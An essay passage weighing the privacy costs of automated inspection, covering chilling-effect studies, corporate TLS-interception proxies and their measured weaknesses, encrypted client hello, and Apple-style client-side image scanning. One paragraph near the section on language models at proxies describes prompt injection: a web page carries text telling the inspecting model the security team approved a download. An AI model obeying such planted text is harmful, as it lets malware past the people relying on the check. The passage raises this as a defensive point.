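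The study has no true control group, and some readers may have found the same information elsewhere. More importantly for Posner's view, readers were reacting to a government programme that used both software and human analysts, so the traffic can't show whether software alone would have put them off.

A randomised experiment comes closer to testing this. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues studied 827 Swiss internet users over six weeks. At each of 19 prompts, participants read a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Both mentioned the collection of personal data in a randomly chosen 70% of cases. For example, one control article reported a new abortion ban in US states, while the matching article about data collection described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

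When the material mentioned data collection, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question about it fell by 23%. These effects were small and mostly temporary. Participants who happened to see more of this material over the six weeks were less comfortable overall with searching, but not with the other two activities.

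The material raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, so something else in the articles may have contributed to the effect. But the experiment may underestimate the total effect, because participants already lived with constant data collection, and some later said they hold back more in daily life than they did in a study run by a university they trusted.

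The evidence on chatbots is mostly self-reported. Nine participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that the government might see their questions about sexual and reproductive health, including abortion. One thought that certain prompts, combined with an IP address, could draw attention to a person in Texas. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who share a chatbot account. Some avoided topics, toned down intimate questions or wrote more formally because another user might look. They could be more self-conscious with friends and siblings than with strangers, so it evidently matters a lot who the human reader is.

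Other studies found little caution among chatbot users. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

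Ignorance may explain part of this. Only 25% of respondents to DuckDuckGo's *Survey* realised that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo, which sells itself on privacy, ran the survey of 1,944 US adults itself, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026). Monitoring can't chill people who don't know about it, so a company that hides its scanning may cause less chilling than one that announces it. But hiding it also takes away users' chance to decide what to reveal.

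### Five separate costs

Inspection systems differ in which harms they cause. There are five to measure:

1. Exposure to staff. A flag can put a private message in front of an employee or contractor. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, quotes OpenAI's statement that a small trained team reviews the chats of users who appear to plan harm to others.
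2. Breach of stored plaintext. Anything an operator keeps in readable form can leak. In December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private files of chat logs through an unprotected cloud system, as Tran and colleagues recount.
3. Wrongful suspicion. An innocent person may lose an account, face questions from an employer or come to the attention of the police.
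4. Chilling. People may stop asking or saying lawful things, including people whom the software would never flag.
5. Extension to new purposes. The New York Review of Books summarises Posner's later view that computer analysis of everyone's calls costs little liberty as long as it looks only for terrorists. But an operator can change what the software looks for much more easily than it could build the system in the first place.

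Posner's claim that sifting keeps messages from human readers applies mainly to one cost, exposure to staff. The other four can arise even if no employee opens a message.

### A scanner that reports only to its user

The fraud check on Ben's own phone warns only him. If it also sends and stores nothing, and Ben can turn it off, any privacy lost comes from the machine reading itself.

No staff see Ben's messages, and there is no new store of text to steal, so he loses no privacy on the access account. He loses none on the control account either, because he decides whether the check runs. The message still goes only to him. A false warning could make him distrust an honest sender, who never agreed to the check, but this is a much smaller harm than a report to the police.

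A chilling effect seems unlikely, though there are hints that even private monitoring can affect people. In *I, Robot* (2025), a researcher who logged their own everyday conversations for seven months noticed growing self-censorship within the first two weeks. This is one person's diary, and the researcher was troubled by the permanent record, which Ben's phone doesn't make. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that seven participants became more careful about what they sent to chatbots after using a privacy panel. They held back because they had learned something useful about their own data, so a change in behaviour isn't always harmful.

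Posner's conclusion is therefore right about this scanner. It is harmless because its results reach nobody with power over Ben, which matters more than whether the software is sentient. The remaining risk is that whoever controls the app's updates could extend it to new purposes. For example, they could make it report its findings to a server without changing the warnings Ben sees.

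## Decrypting traffic at the edge of a company network

The fraud check on Ben's phone reports only to Ben. But if he reads his private mail on a laptop owned by the bank he works for, software that reports to the bank may read it too. Many companies send their staff's web traffic through a proxy, a server that relays connections between the company network and the internet, and some use the proxy for TLS interception.

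### How the proxy reads a private page

Interception of Ben's webmail takes five steps:

1. Before Ben receives the laptop, the bank's administrators add the bank's own root certificate to its list of trusted roots. The proxy holds the matching private key.
2. Ben's browser sends its greeting to the webmail site. The proxy catches the greeting and answers in the site's place.
3. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real site, receives the real certificate and should check it as carefully as a browser would.
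4. The proxy creates a new certificate for the webmail domain, signs it with the bank's key and sends it to the browser. The signature leads to a root on the laptop's list, so the browser accepts the certificate without a warning.
5. Two encrypted connections now exist, one from the laptop to the proxy and one from the proxy to the site. Between them, the proxy holds Ben's password and messages in readable form. Software there can search for malware, compare outgoing text with customer records, and block or log what it finds.

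The certificate in step 4 is a forgery, since the webmail company never asked for it. Ben would probably notice only if he opened the certificate's details and saw that his employer had issued it. Some companies set each computer to use the proxy, while others divert traffic to it inside the network, which requires no laptop setup beyond the root certificate. A proxy can intercept encrypted email connections in the same way.

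The bank's private key needs strong protection, because a thief who copies it can create a certificate for any website, and every laptop in the bank will accept it.

### Traffic that the proxy leaves alone

Most companies don't want to read their staff's medical or banking pages, so administrators keep a bypass list of sites whose connections the proxy passes on without decrypting. According to *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026), a proxy usually reads the site name in the browser's opening message, connects to the site to fetch its certificate, and looks up the site's category or reputation. It then decrypts the connection, blocks it, or lets it through undecrypted. The name can differ from the real destination, especially for connected devices and traffic between programs, so the proxy also checks other evidence, such as the internet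 address.

The bypass list also includes software that fails when the company tries to decrypt its traffic. An app with certificate pinning accepts only the keys or certificates that its developer has specified, so it rejects the forged certificate and refuses to connect. The company then has to exempt the app or ban it.

Pinning doesn't protect browser traffic from a proxy run by the computer's owner. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues explain in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017) that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the pinning check when a certificate led to a root certificate that an administrator had installed. They interpret this as the browser makers' tacit approval of intercepting HTTPS, which is web traffic protected by TLS.

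*Okara* (2026), a study of 37,349 Android apps, found 8,374 with flaws that would let an attacker in the middle intercept their connections. It excludes pinning failures from that total because an attacker could exploit them only after installing a root certificate on the phone, which is seldom practical. Employers that manage their staff's phones routinely install such certificates.

Every exemption also gives attackers a way to avoid inspection. The SesameOp malware collected its commands from a reputable AI service, and a proxy that exempted that service would have passed the traffic on unread. The proxy also can't decrypt traffic from a visitor's phone or an employee's own laptop unless the owner agrees to install the company's root certificate.

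### How a website can recognise a proxy

A browser's greeting lists the ciphers and optional features it supports, in a particular order. After connecting, the browser also sends a line of text, the User-Agent header, that names the browser and operating system. A proxy usually passes this header on unchanged but conducts the outside handshake with its own TLS software. If the browser is Chrome, the website therefore receives a header that names Chrome and a greeting that Chrome could not have produced.

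Durumeric and colleagues used this mismatch to measure interception. They recorded the greetings of the four most popular browsers on many systems, and tested 104 other products. For example, none of the browsers had ever supported an optional feature called Heartbeat, so any greeting that offered it came from other software. Every product had its own recognisable greeting except eight unwanted programs built with the same development kit.

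The researchers then applied these rules to 7.75 billion handshakes. They found interception in 4.0% of connections to the servers that Firefox contacts for updates, 6.2% of connections to a set of popular shopping sites, and 10.9% of connections to Cloudflare, a large content delivery network. Two earlier studies had found rates of 0.2% and 0.4%.

The Cloudflare figure is the least certain of the three. Its raw rate was 31%, because many automated programs give false browser names. Durumeric and colleagues removed greetings that appeared with fewer than 50 different User-Agent headers, and kept only large US networks that mainly serve end users. They warn that abuse may still inflate the result. The result could also be too low, since a proxy that copies the browser's greeting leaves no mismatch to find.

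At the shopping sites, company proxies accounted for 35% of the intercepted connections that the researchers could attribute, and antivirus programs on people's own computers accounted for 58%. If the intercepted connections they couldn't attribute followed a similar pattern, company proxies handled roughly 2% of all connections to those sites. Nearly half of the interception at the Firefox servers came from unidentified Android software, mostly on mobile networks.

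### What interception did to security

To measure the effect on security, Durumeric and colleagues graded each outside connection on a four-point scale:

- A means as secure and fast as a modern browser's connection.
- B means weaker settings than ideal, but no known attack.
- C means that a known attack applies.
- F means that an attacker on the route could intercept and decrypt the connection, for instance because the proxy doesn't check certificates.

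They compared this grade with the one that the browser named in the User-Agent header would have earned without a proxy.

| Intercepted connections at | Less secure | Severely broken (F) | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites, all interception | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Shopping sites, network proxies only | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |
| Cloudflare, US | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

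The paper's introduction gives higher shares of less secure connections at the three places (97%, 32% and 54%) than the table does, but the grade changes it lists add up to the table's figures. Proxies sometimes helped people with very old browsers by connecting to the website with newer ciphers than those browsers could use. This happened more often at Cloudflare partly because its data came from 2016, after experts had begun to advise against an old cipher that some browsers still offered.

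The third row matters most for employers because it covers connections whose headers showed that they had passed through a device on the network. More than half of these connections were vulnerable to an attacker who could place a machine between the company and the website.

The grades probably overstate the proxies' security. Modern browsers also run checks outside the TLS handshake, such as comparing certificates with a built-in list of revoked ones. None of the tested products ran these checks, and a browser behind a proxy can't run them because it never receives the website's real certificate.

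Durumeric and colleagues also tested twelve company appliances with their default settings. One earned an A because it copied the browser's list of ciphers. Six earned a C and five an F. Better settings were often available but hard to find. Cisco's appliance let administrators choose the ciphers by typing into a text box with no documentation or list of options. The researchers also examined the 25 large networks with the highest interception rates and one dominant product, which mostly belonged to financial firms, government agencies and schools or universities. Interception had weakened security in all of them except one bank's network.

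### Thirteen appliances on a test bench

Company appliances deserve more scrutiny than antivirus programs because one flawed device can expose hundreds of people. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, examined thirteen appliances, from free software to expensive products for large companies, between July 2017 and March 2018. They connected a Windows computer to a web server through each appliance and made the server present 32 kinds of faulty certificate, all of which a good appliance would have refused.

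Four appliances did not check certificates by default, and one of them still didn't after the researchers turned checking on. If an attacker presents a fake certificate for Ben's webmail, such an appliance accepts it and issues its own valid certificate to Ben's laptop. Ben's browser then shows a secure connection to his mail provider while the attacker reads the traffic. Eleven appliances accepted certificates signed with MD5, a broken method for fingerprinting data that lets attackers forge signatures. Only three checked whether the issuer had revoked a certificate.

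Three products came with a root certificate and private key that were the same in every copy. Anyone could install a trial version, extract the key and use it to impersonate websites to other customers who had kept the default. One supplier wrongly stated in its documentation that the appliance generated its key during installation. Another, Trend Micro, had encrypted its key with the passphrase "trend", which the researchers guessed with a list of common English words.

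Waked and colleagues reported the flaws from a first round of tests to six suppliers. Three replied, one of them with an automatic response. Some products then got worse between versions. Netgate, which distributes the pfSense firewall, said that it opposes TLS interception in principle but includes it because customers often ask for it.

Both studies tested default settings, so a careful administrator could have done better than the laboratory results suggest. The measurements of real traffic reflect the settings companies actually used, and they indicate that many administrators did not do better, since most connections through network proxies were severely broken.

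US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, had already warned about the problem in March 2017. Its *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* explains that a computer behind a proxy can verify only its connection to the proxy and must rely on the proxy to verify the rest of the path. US-CERT advised organisations to visit a public site with deliberately faulty certificates in their browsers and check that the proxy refuses every connection an ordinary browser would refuse. The US health department (HHS) passed the warning on to hospitals and insurers in a newsletter, *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks and “HTTPS Inspection Products”*.

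Suppliers disputed how far the warning applied to them. F5, which makes network equipment, replied that its product avoids nearly all the risks when properly configured, and that most of the security depends on the customer's configuration. Palo Alto Networks' *Safely inspecting SSL transactions* claims that the company's decryption avoids the problem because it leaves the negotiated encryption settings intact. Neither company's appliance was among those the two research teams tested, so their claims lack independent confirmation.

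### How far the old results still apply

These measurements are eight to eleven years old, and comparable newer ones are hard to find. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (October 2026) still cites the 4 to 10% range from Durumeric and colleagues, which is too old to use as an estimate of how much interception happens today.

The specific weaknesses have probably become rarer, because TLS 1.3 has removed many of the old ciphers behind the bad grades and software libraries have dropped others. But browser makers update their security every few weeks, appliances still have to keep up, and the person using the laptop still can't see when one falls behind. Finding out how current products perform would require new tests, with at least some of the products chosen and configured by people other than the suppliers.

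### Why companies intercept anyway

Companies have reasons to accept these risks. Malware often arrives over encrypted connections, and stolen files leave over them. An employee may upload a customer list to a private mailbox, deliberately or by mistake, and the site name alone won't reveal what was uploaded. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot also list as reasons trying to recognise disguised sensitive data, and keeping recordings of network traffic to investigate a break-in later or show that the company follows industry standards.

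Campling and colleagues note that wholesale finance companies, for example, may also be legally required to keep complete records of communications with outsiders, to reduce insider trading. A trader who uses a private webmail account leaves a gap in those records. A firm can record its own mail and chat systems without a proxy, so interception mainly helps it find or stop the use of other channels.

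The company could instead run the inspection on the laptop, where the files and pages are already readable. Durumeric and colleagues urge antivirus makers to reconsider interception for this reason. The same argument applies to many company proxies, because a company that can install a root certificate on a device can usually install security software there too. Defenders of the proxy can answer that an intruder who takes over a laptop may switch off its security software but has no control over the proxy, and that a single checkpoint is easier to manage than thousands of laptops. These are good reasons to keep some inspection at the network's edge, but they don't show that it has to cover Ben's private mailbox.

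Skilled attackers can also defeat the proxy with fairly little effort. They can encrypt their data separately before sending it, as the operators of SesameOp did, or write new malware that matches no known fingerprint. Interception therefore probably works best against careless employees and common attacks.

Little independent evidence exists on how many attacks or leaks companies catch by decrypting traffic. The measurements above cover interception and its side effects, and the arguments in its favour are about what companies need. Neither includes a count of the attacks or leaks that companies stopped only because they had decrypted the traffic. Suppliers have an interest in reporting large numbers of blocked threats, and their totals don't show how many of those a mail filter or the laptop's own software would have blocked anyway. The third premise of the argument for reading private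 content, that automated reading finds the attacks with tolerable error, is therefore largely untested for network decryption.

### Keeping visibility inside the company's own data centre

Companies also monitor traffic between their own servers, for example when a bank's website requests an account balance from an internal database. Some companies delayed adopting TLS 1.3 because it prevented them from decrypting this traffic with a copied long-term key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on this problem with banks and equipment suppliers, including JP Morgan Chase, US Bank and F5. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final guide, Special Publication 1800-37, in September 2025.

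According to NIST's *Now Available*, the guide covers only application servers inside data centres the company controls. An earlier draft, NIST (2023), lists four purposes: finding faults, monitoring performance, assessing possible threats as they occur, and investigating past incidents. Finding faults and investigating incidents require stored traffic that staff can decrypt later.

The project explored three methods. In the first, a server uses the same Diffie-Hellman key pair for a limited period, and a key-management system gives the monitoring tool a copy. In the second, the monitoring tool receives the session keys of individual connections and uses them to decrypt recorded traffic. In the third, a machine in the middle has a separate TLS connection on each side, much like Ben's proxy. NIST's *Build Implementation* explains that this machine can also register its session keys so that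 staff can decrypt the traffic later.

The July 2026 revision of TLS 1.3 has since ruled out the first method, which reuses a key share as Enterprise TLS does, although NIST had described its designs as compliant with the standard. The other two methods don't depend on reuse, but they give up some forward secrecy in practice. If a bank stores both the encrypted traffic and its session keys, a thief who steals both can read the traffic. Deleting the keys automatically after a short period would limit this risk.

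Monitoring inside the data centre intrudes much less on privacy than intercepting staff's web browsing. The bank's servers already hold the account data in readable form, and Ben's private email never passes through them. But network staff may see customer data that previously only the application could access. Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025) describe their guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, as an example of practices that businesses may adopt voluntarily, with no regulatory force.

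### Hidden site names

A proxy needs the site name to apply a bypass list, and the Encrypted Client Hello extension hides that name from the network. Rescorla and colleagues published the standard in March 2026, but browsers and Cloudflare had adopted drafts of it much earlier.

Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains over six months for *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*. By February 2025 about 1.1 million (8.2%) supported the extension. Cloudflare, which had switched it on by default for customers on its free plan, ran 99.99% of those. Between April and September 2025 a median of about 21% of Firefox's daily users made at least one connection with the extension. Firefox made roughly 180 million such connections a day, compared with more than 60 billion in which it sent only a dummy version. Browsers send the dummy so that a network that blocks the extension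 will block ordinary traffic too.

Among about 150,000 sites with the extension, 8.9% still exposed their own domain name while a page loaded, often because an address such as the "www" version lacked the protection. These figures predate the final standard, so adoption may well be higher now.

Campling and colleagues argue that the extension could harm privacy in companies. A proxy that can't tell a clinic's site from a file-sharing site may have to decrypt both, where before it could have left the clinic's traffic encrypted. The argument is plausible, but the paper is an unfinished draft, and two of its five authors work for Broadcom, which sells such proxies. The paper also describes how a company can often switch the extension off on managed laptops, or run its own address lookup and remove the keys that browsers need to use the extension. These steps restore the bypass list without any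 extra decryption, so a company that can take them doesn't have to decrypt everything.

Personal devices are harder to manage. A school that filters pupils' own phones by site name has no root certificate on them and can't change their settings. It may have to choose between blocking whole ranges of internet addresses, letting traffic through unchecked, and requiring pupils to install its certificate before they join the network.

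### Protection against future quantum computers

Today's elliptic-curve key exchange would fail against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. Someone can record traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists, which is a serious worry for medical records or trade secrets that must stay private for decades. Post-quantum key exchange relies on mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

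In *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven protocols. About 9.1% of the web servers they sampled supported post-quantum algorithms. For five of the other protocols, including three for email, support was below 1%. The sample covered sites' own servers, and support is more common among the large delivery networks and cloud providers that stand in front of many popular sites.

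An intercepting proxy can remove this protection without anyone noticing. Ben's browser and the website may both support post-quantum key exchange, but the browser negotiates only with the proxy. If the proxy's software is older, it agrees on ordinary keys with the website, and anyone who records that connection can save it in case it can be decrypted later. The connection inside the building could even be post-quantum while the exposed one outside is not. This follows from the structure that US-CERT described in 2017. There seems to be no published measurement of how often it happens, but a company can check its own proxy by visiting a test site that displays the details of the handshake it received.

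A proxy that supports only TLS 1.2 can't offer the new algorithms, which is one reason NIST wants companies to stop delaying TLS 1.3 for the sake of monitoring.

### Language models and employees' chatbot prompts

Once traffic is readable, any software can analyse it, including a language model. Older leak-prevention tools look for patterns such as card numbers, or for particular words and files, so they would miss an email that describes a planned merger without naming either company. A language model might recognise what the email is about, but it could also summarise Ben's private correspondence for his manager, so better detection can come with a greater loss of privacy.

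Chatbot prompts are a good example because they often contain information a company wants to keep private. Suppose Ben, who works at a bank, pastes a list of customers with overdue loans into a chatbot on his own account and asks for a polite reminder letter. The chatbot company receives the names and debts, and the bank may have broken its promises to those customers. A proxy that decrypts the connection can stop the prompt before it leaves the bank's network. Without decryption, the bank could tell from the site name only that Ben was using a chatbot.

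The next day Ben asks the same chatbot whether his chest pains could come from stress, and the proxy reads this too. The survey by Tran and colleagues showed that such questions are common, and an employer has power over the person asking. A searchable archive of every prompt would intrude on Ben's privacy much more than an automatic check that blocks customer names and retains no other content, even if the bank had created the archive only to prevent leaks.

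As a less intrusive option, the bank can provide a chatbot under its own contract, keep whatever logs it needs from that service, and block other chatbots by site name. Staff then know which tool the bank monitors, and the proxy doesn't have to read prompts to any other service. Some people will switch to their own phones if their preferred chatbot is blocked, but the proxy couldn't have read prompts sent from those phones anyway.

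### Plaintext that leaves the building

Some suppliers run the proxy as a cloud service, so Ben's traffic may also be decrypted on the computers of a company he has never heard of. These services were already common enough in 2016 for Durumeric and colleagues to try to test one from Zscaler, but the company didn't give them a trial. They examined traffic from its networks instead, and would have graded the most common greeting no better than B because it offered no ciphers with forward secrecy.

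A cloud proxy collects readable traffic from many customers in one place, which makes it an attractive target. If the supplier sends the text to a language model that another company hosts, that company also handles Ben's messages. The bank has to find out how long each of them stores the text, whether either uses it to train models, and which staff can read it. Running an open model on the bank's own hardware avoids the extra transfer, but it takes more maintenance and the model is usually weaker.

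Language models also have a weakness that pattern matching doesn't. An attacker who controls a web page can include text addressed to the model, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the download, and a model that follows this text may let the file through. A model's output therefore should not be able to overrule a match with known malware.

It is unclear whether a model at the proxy catches more than existing tools do. There seem to be no independent tests of this use, and suppliers choose the conditions of their own tests. A useful test would plant the same attacks and leaks in two similar networks, decrypt the traffic in only one, and count what the proxy caught there that the mail filters and laptop software missed.

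## Scanning messages on the user's device

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own device, before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it, and may report the result to someone else. Unlike the bank's proxy, the scanner doesn't have to decrypt Ben's traffic, because his messages are already readable on his phone at those points. Governments and child-protection organisations mainly want client-side scanning to find child abuse images in end-to-end encrypted apps, where the service can no longer look for them on its own servers.

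### How a scan works

Fourteen security researchers set out the usual sequence in a report that became the main case against the technique (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Bugs in our Pockets*). For images that are already known, it goes like this:

1. The service chooses a method for making perceptual hashes. An organisation that may legally hold abuse images uses it to turn its collection into a list of fingerprints.
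2. The service installs the list on users' phones through ordinary software updates, and keeps it current in the same way.
3. When Ana attaches a photo, her phone computes its fingerprint and compares it with the list.
4. If the photo matches, the phone alerts the service, whose computers will probably check it again before an employee looks at it.
5. The employee reports a confirmed match to the police or a clearing house. In some designs the phone blocks the photo or warns Ana instead.

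A fingerprint is a string of bits. The software typically counts the places where two fingerprints differ and treats them as a match if the count is within a set limit. For example, 10010011 and 10010111 differ in one place, so they match under a limit of two. With a higher limit, the software matches more edited copies of a listed image, but also more unrelated photos.

If the scanner uses a classifier instead, the organisation trains it on abuse images and harmless ones, and the phone runs it on Ana's photo.

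People can avoid a scanner that runs inside a single app by switching to another app, but a scanner that is part of the operating system can monitor every app and read anything stored on the phone.

### Apple's 2021 design

In August 2021 Apple became the first large company to announce a detailed plan for client-side scanning. The plan covered photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, but not adults' messages. Apple outlined the system in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and, in a separate security review (Apple, 2021), examined how people might misuse it.

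Apple's hashing method, NeuralHash, reduced each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint. A fingerprint could enter the match list only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it independently, so that no single government could add an image. Apple planned to include the same encrypted list in the operating system on every phone.

The phone would compare each photo with the list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the items two parties have in common without revealing the rest. The phone's owner would not learn whether a photo matched, and Apple would learn nothing about photos that didn't match. The phone would then put the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher" and upload the voucher with the photo.

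Apple's servers could open the vouchers only after an account had collected about 30 matches. This limit relied on threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them. In the simplest version, the secret s is the height at which the line y = s + ax, with a random slope a, crosses the vertical axis. Each share is another point on the line. One point reveals nothing about s, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points fix the line. Fixing a polynomial of degree 29 requires 30 points. Each matching photo would give Apple one share of the account's key.

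Phones would also upload some fake vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches until they passed the threshold. After that, Apple's employees would look at the low-resolution copies. If they confirmed that the images showed abuse, they would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million harmless photos and found three false matches. It assumed a much higher error rate when it set the threshold at 30 matches, aiming to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion.

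Outsiders soon extracted an early version of NeuralHash from Apple's software. Abelson and colleagues write that within 48 hours of its publication, anonymous programmers had made pictures whose fingerprints matched those of unrelated images. Apple had planned for this with a second, secret hash on its servers and with human review, so a fake match alone would probably not have led to a report.

Privacy groups objected more to what Apple's system might later be used for. Apple announced a delay in September 2021, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned of "broader abuses" (Fortune, 2021). It dropped the plan in December 2022 and said that companies could protect children without combing through personal data (KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*).

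Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, gave fuller reasons in a letter to a child-safety group in August 2023. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reprints the letter in full. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that one government's system could lead others to demand the same for other kinds of data. He also mentioned innocent parents on other platforms who came under suspicion for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

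Neuenschwander did not point to any flaw in the cryptography. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) suggests that Apple's staff had disagreed about the plan from the start, and that public criticism strengthened the plan's internal opponents. This is a guess, but it would explain how Apple, which had defended the design in detail in 2021, could reject it without announcing any new technical finding.

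### The case against scanning, and a reply from GCHQ

Abelson and colleagues' argument applies to any system that scans all users' devices, not only Apple's. It has five premises:

1. The scanner searches everyone's device without a warrant or any suspicion.
2. Offenders who understand the scanner can avoid it or flood it with false alarms.
3. Whoever controls the list or the software can add new targets.
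4. The scanner gives hackers, corrupt insiders and abusive partners new ways to reach what is on a phone.
5. The list has to stay secret, so the public can't check what the scanner looks for.

They conclude that no one can deploy such a system safely, and that countries which prohibit bulk interception should prohibit it as well.

The most detailed reply came from Levy and Robinson (2022), two senior officials at the intelligence agency GCHQ writing in a personal capacity. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, they wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations.

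Levy and Robinson don't deny that the scanner would check innocent people's photos, but they point out that many services already check everyone's photos on their servers, which end-to-end encryption prevents. In 2021 the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 industry reports of suspected abuse material and passed 20,038 on to investigators. Levy and Robinson link industry reports to more than 6,500 arrests or police interviews and to action to protect more than 8,700 children.

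They also admit that nobody can yet connect individual reports to convictions. In *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, Anderson (2022) estimates that the reports led to about 750 prosecutions, less than 3% of all prosecutions for indecent images. Anderson, a co-author of *Bugs in our Pockets*, adds that relatives and others known to the child commit most sexual violence against children, which image scanning does little to prevent. The figure of 750 is rough, and even if it is right, a report can matter without a prosecution if it leads to an arrest or a child's removal from danger. But all these figures come from scanning on servers, so they don't show how many offenders a scanner on the phone would find.

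Phones also hold material that people haven't uploaded to a server, such as notes, drafts and pictures they never meant to share. Abelson and colleagues argue that a small software change could extend a scanner from outgoing photos to everything on the device.

**Evasion.** Abelson and colleagues cite experiments in which nearly every test image could be altered to escape matching. Levy and Robinson reply that this matters for some crimes and not for others. Two offenders who trade images both have reason to evade the scanner, but a child being groomed by an adult does not. They also think it is worth catching less careful offenders before those offenders commit worse crimes.

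This is a good reply for grooming, but a weaker one when both people in an encrypted chat are willing offenders. Scanning is therefore least dependable in that case, which is also where the argument for reading private content is strongest.

**New targets.** Levy and Robinson propose that child-protection organisations around the world maintain one consistent list of images, with cryptographic proof that phones hold only that list. Independent auditors would inspect the images privately. Apple's rule that organisations in two countries must list an image had a similar aim, but Abelson and colleagues doubt that such rules can withstand political pressure. Russia and Belarus, for example, could submit the same images. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

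They also cite Green Dam, a program advertised as a pornography filter, which China ordered computer makers to include in 2009. It also looked for political and religious terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Its code was so poor that any website a user visited could take control of the computer. Green Dam is good evidence that a government can use a child-protection tool for censorship, but weaker evidence that a democratic government with independent courts would do so.

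The two sides disagree mainly about how much protection law and institutions can provide. Levy and Robinson expect the legal and policy problems to be harder than the technical ones, but still solvable. Abelson and colleagues think relying on the law alone for protection is very dangerous. Their worry is more convincing for an app or operating system with users in many countries, since the government of a country with weak courts could demand a feature that already exists elsewhere.

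**New weaknesses.** Levy and Robinson compare several ways to divide the matching between phones and servers, each of which exposes something different.

| Where the matching happens | What the service learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely on the phone | Nothing unless a photo matches | Outsiders can study the method and the list |
| Fingerprint on the phone, list on a server | The fingerprint of every photo | The server could learn which known images people share |
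| Phone and server compute together | Almost nothing about the photo | Too slow for perceptual hashes in 2022 |
| Several servers compute on an encrypted photo | Not the photo itself | Slower than a single server |

Keeping the list off the phone protects the list from thieves and offenders, but it makes checks slower or requires more trust in the servers. None of these arrangements protects Ana from someone with access to her phone, such as a controlling partner. Abelson and colleagues note that a system that notifies family members about nude pictures could help an abuser or reveal a teenager's sexuality to their parents.

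Levy and Robinson's private audits are meant to replace public inspection of the secret image list. An auditor can confirm that every image on the list shows abuse, but that doesn't prove the scanner looks only for abuse.

### A scanner with a hidden purpose

Modern perceptual hashes come from neural networks, and the organisation that trains the network can teach it more than one task. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained a network to recognise both copied images and one chosen person's face. It identified that person 67% of the time without getting worse at detecting copied images. An attacker could switch on the face recognition by adding just one image to the list, and an auditor could mistake that image for ordinary illegal material. The network did not recognise other people's faces, so general tests for face recognition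 would not reveal the hidden task.

Levy and Robinson's audited list would not prevent this, because the list would look correct. Someone would also have to examine the network, which may contain millions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, studied tampering with the list of image hashes to make phones flag photos taken at a chosen place, such as one room in an art gallery. Visitors' phones would then act as a camera for whoever received the flagged pictures. Tampering with 5% of the entries produced surveillance rates above 40%. The experiments used Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, with harmless pictures standing in for illegal ones. Hash functions that were better at matching edited copies of illegal images were also more useful for surveillance.

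Both studies assume that the attacker can see the flagged pictures. Apple's employees would have looked at them first, and would presumably have noticed a family portrait or a gallery. That review protects users only if the reviewers are independent of the government that tampered with the system. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would protect a visitor who took two pictures of a painting, but it would do less for the target's mother, who may have hundreds of pictures of her child's face. Neither study found anyone using these methods, but both undermine the claim that matching against a list of abuse images can find only those images.

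### Blocking known images without a report

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and maintains a list of their fingerprints. At least two people assess each image before the IWF adds its fingerprint to the list. The IWF argues that matching known images works and respects privacy. Its *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) proposes "upload prevention", in which the app checks a file's fingerprint against the list before encrypting the file. If the fingerprint matches, the app blocks the upload and the service never sees the message. Otherwise, the app sends the file as usual.

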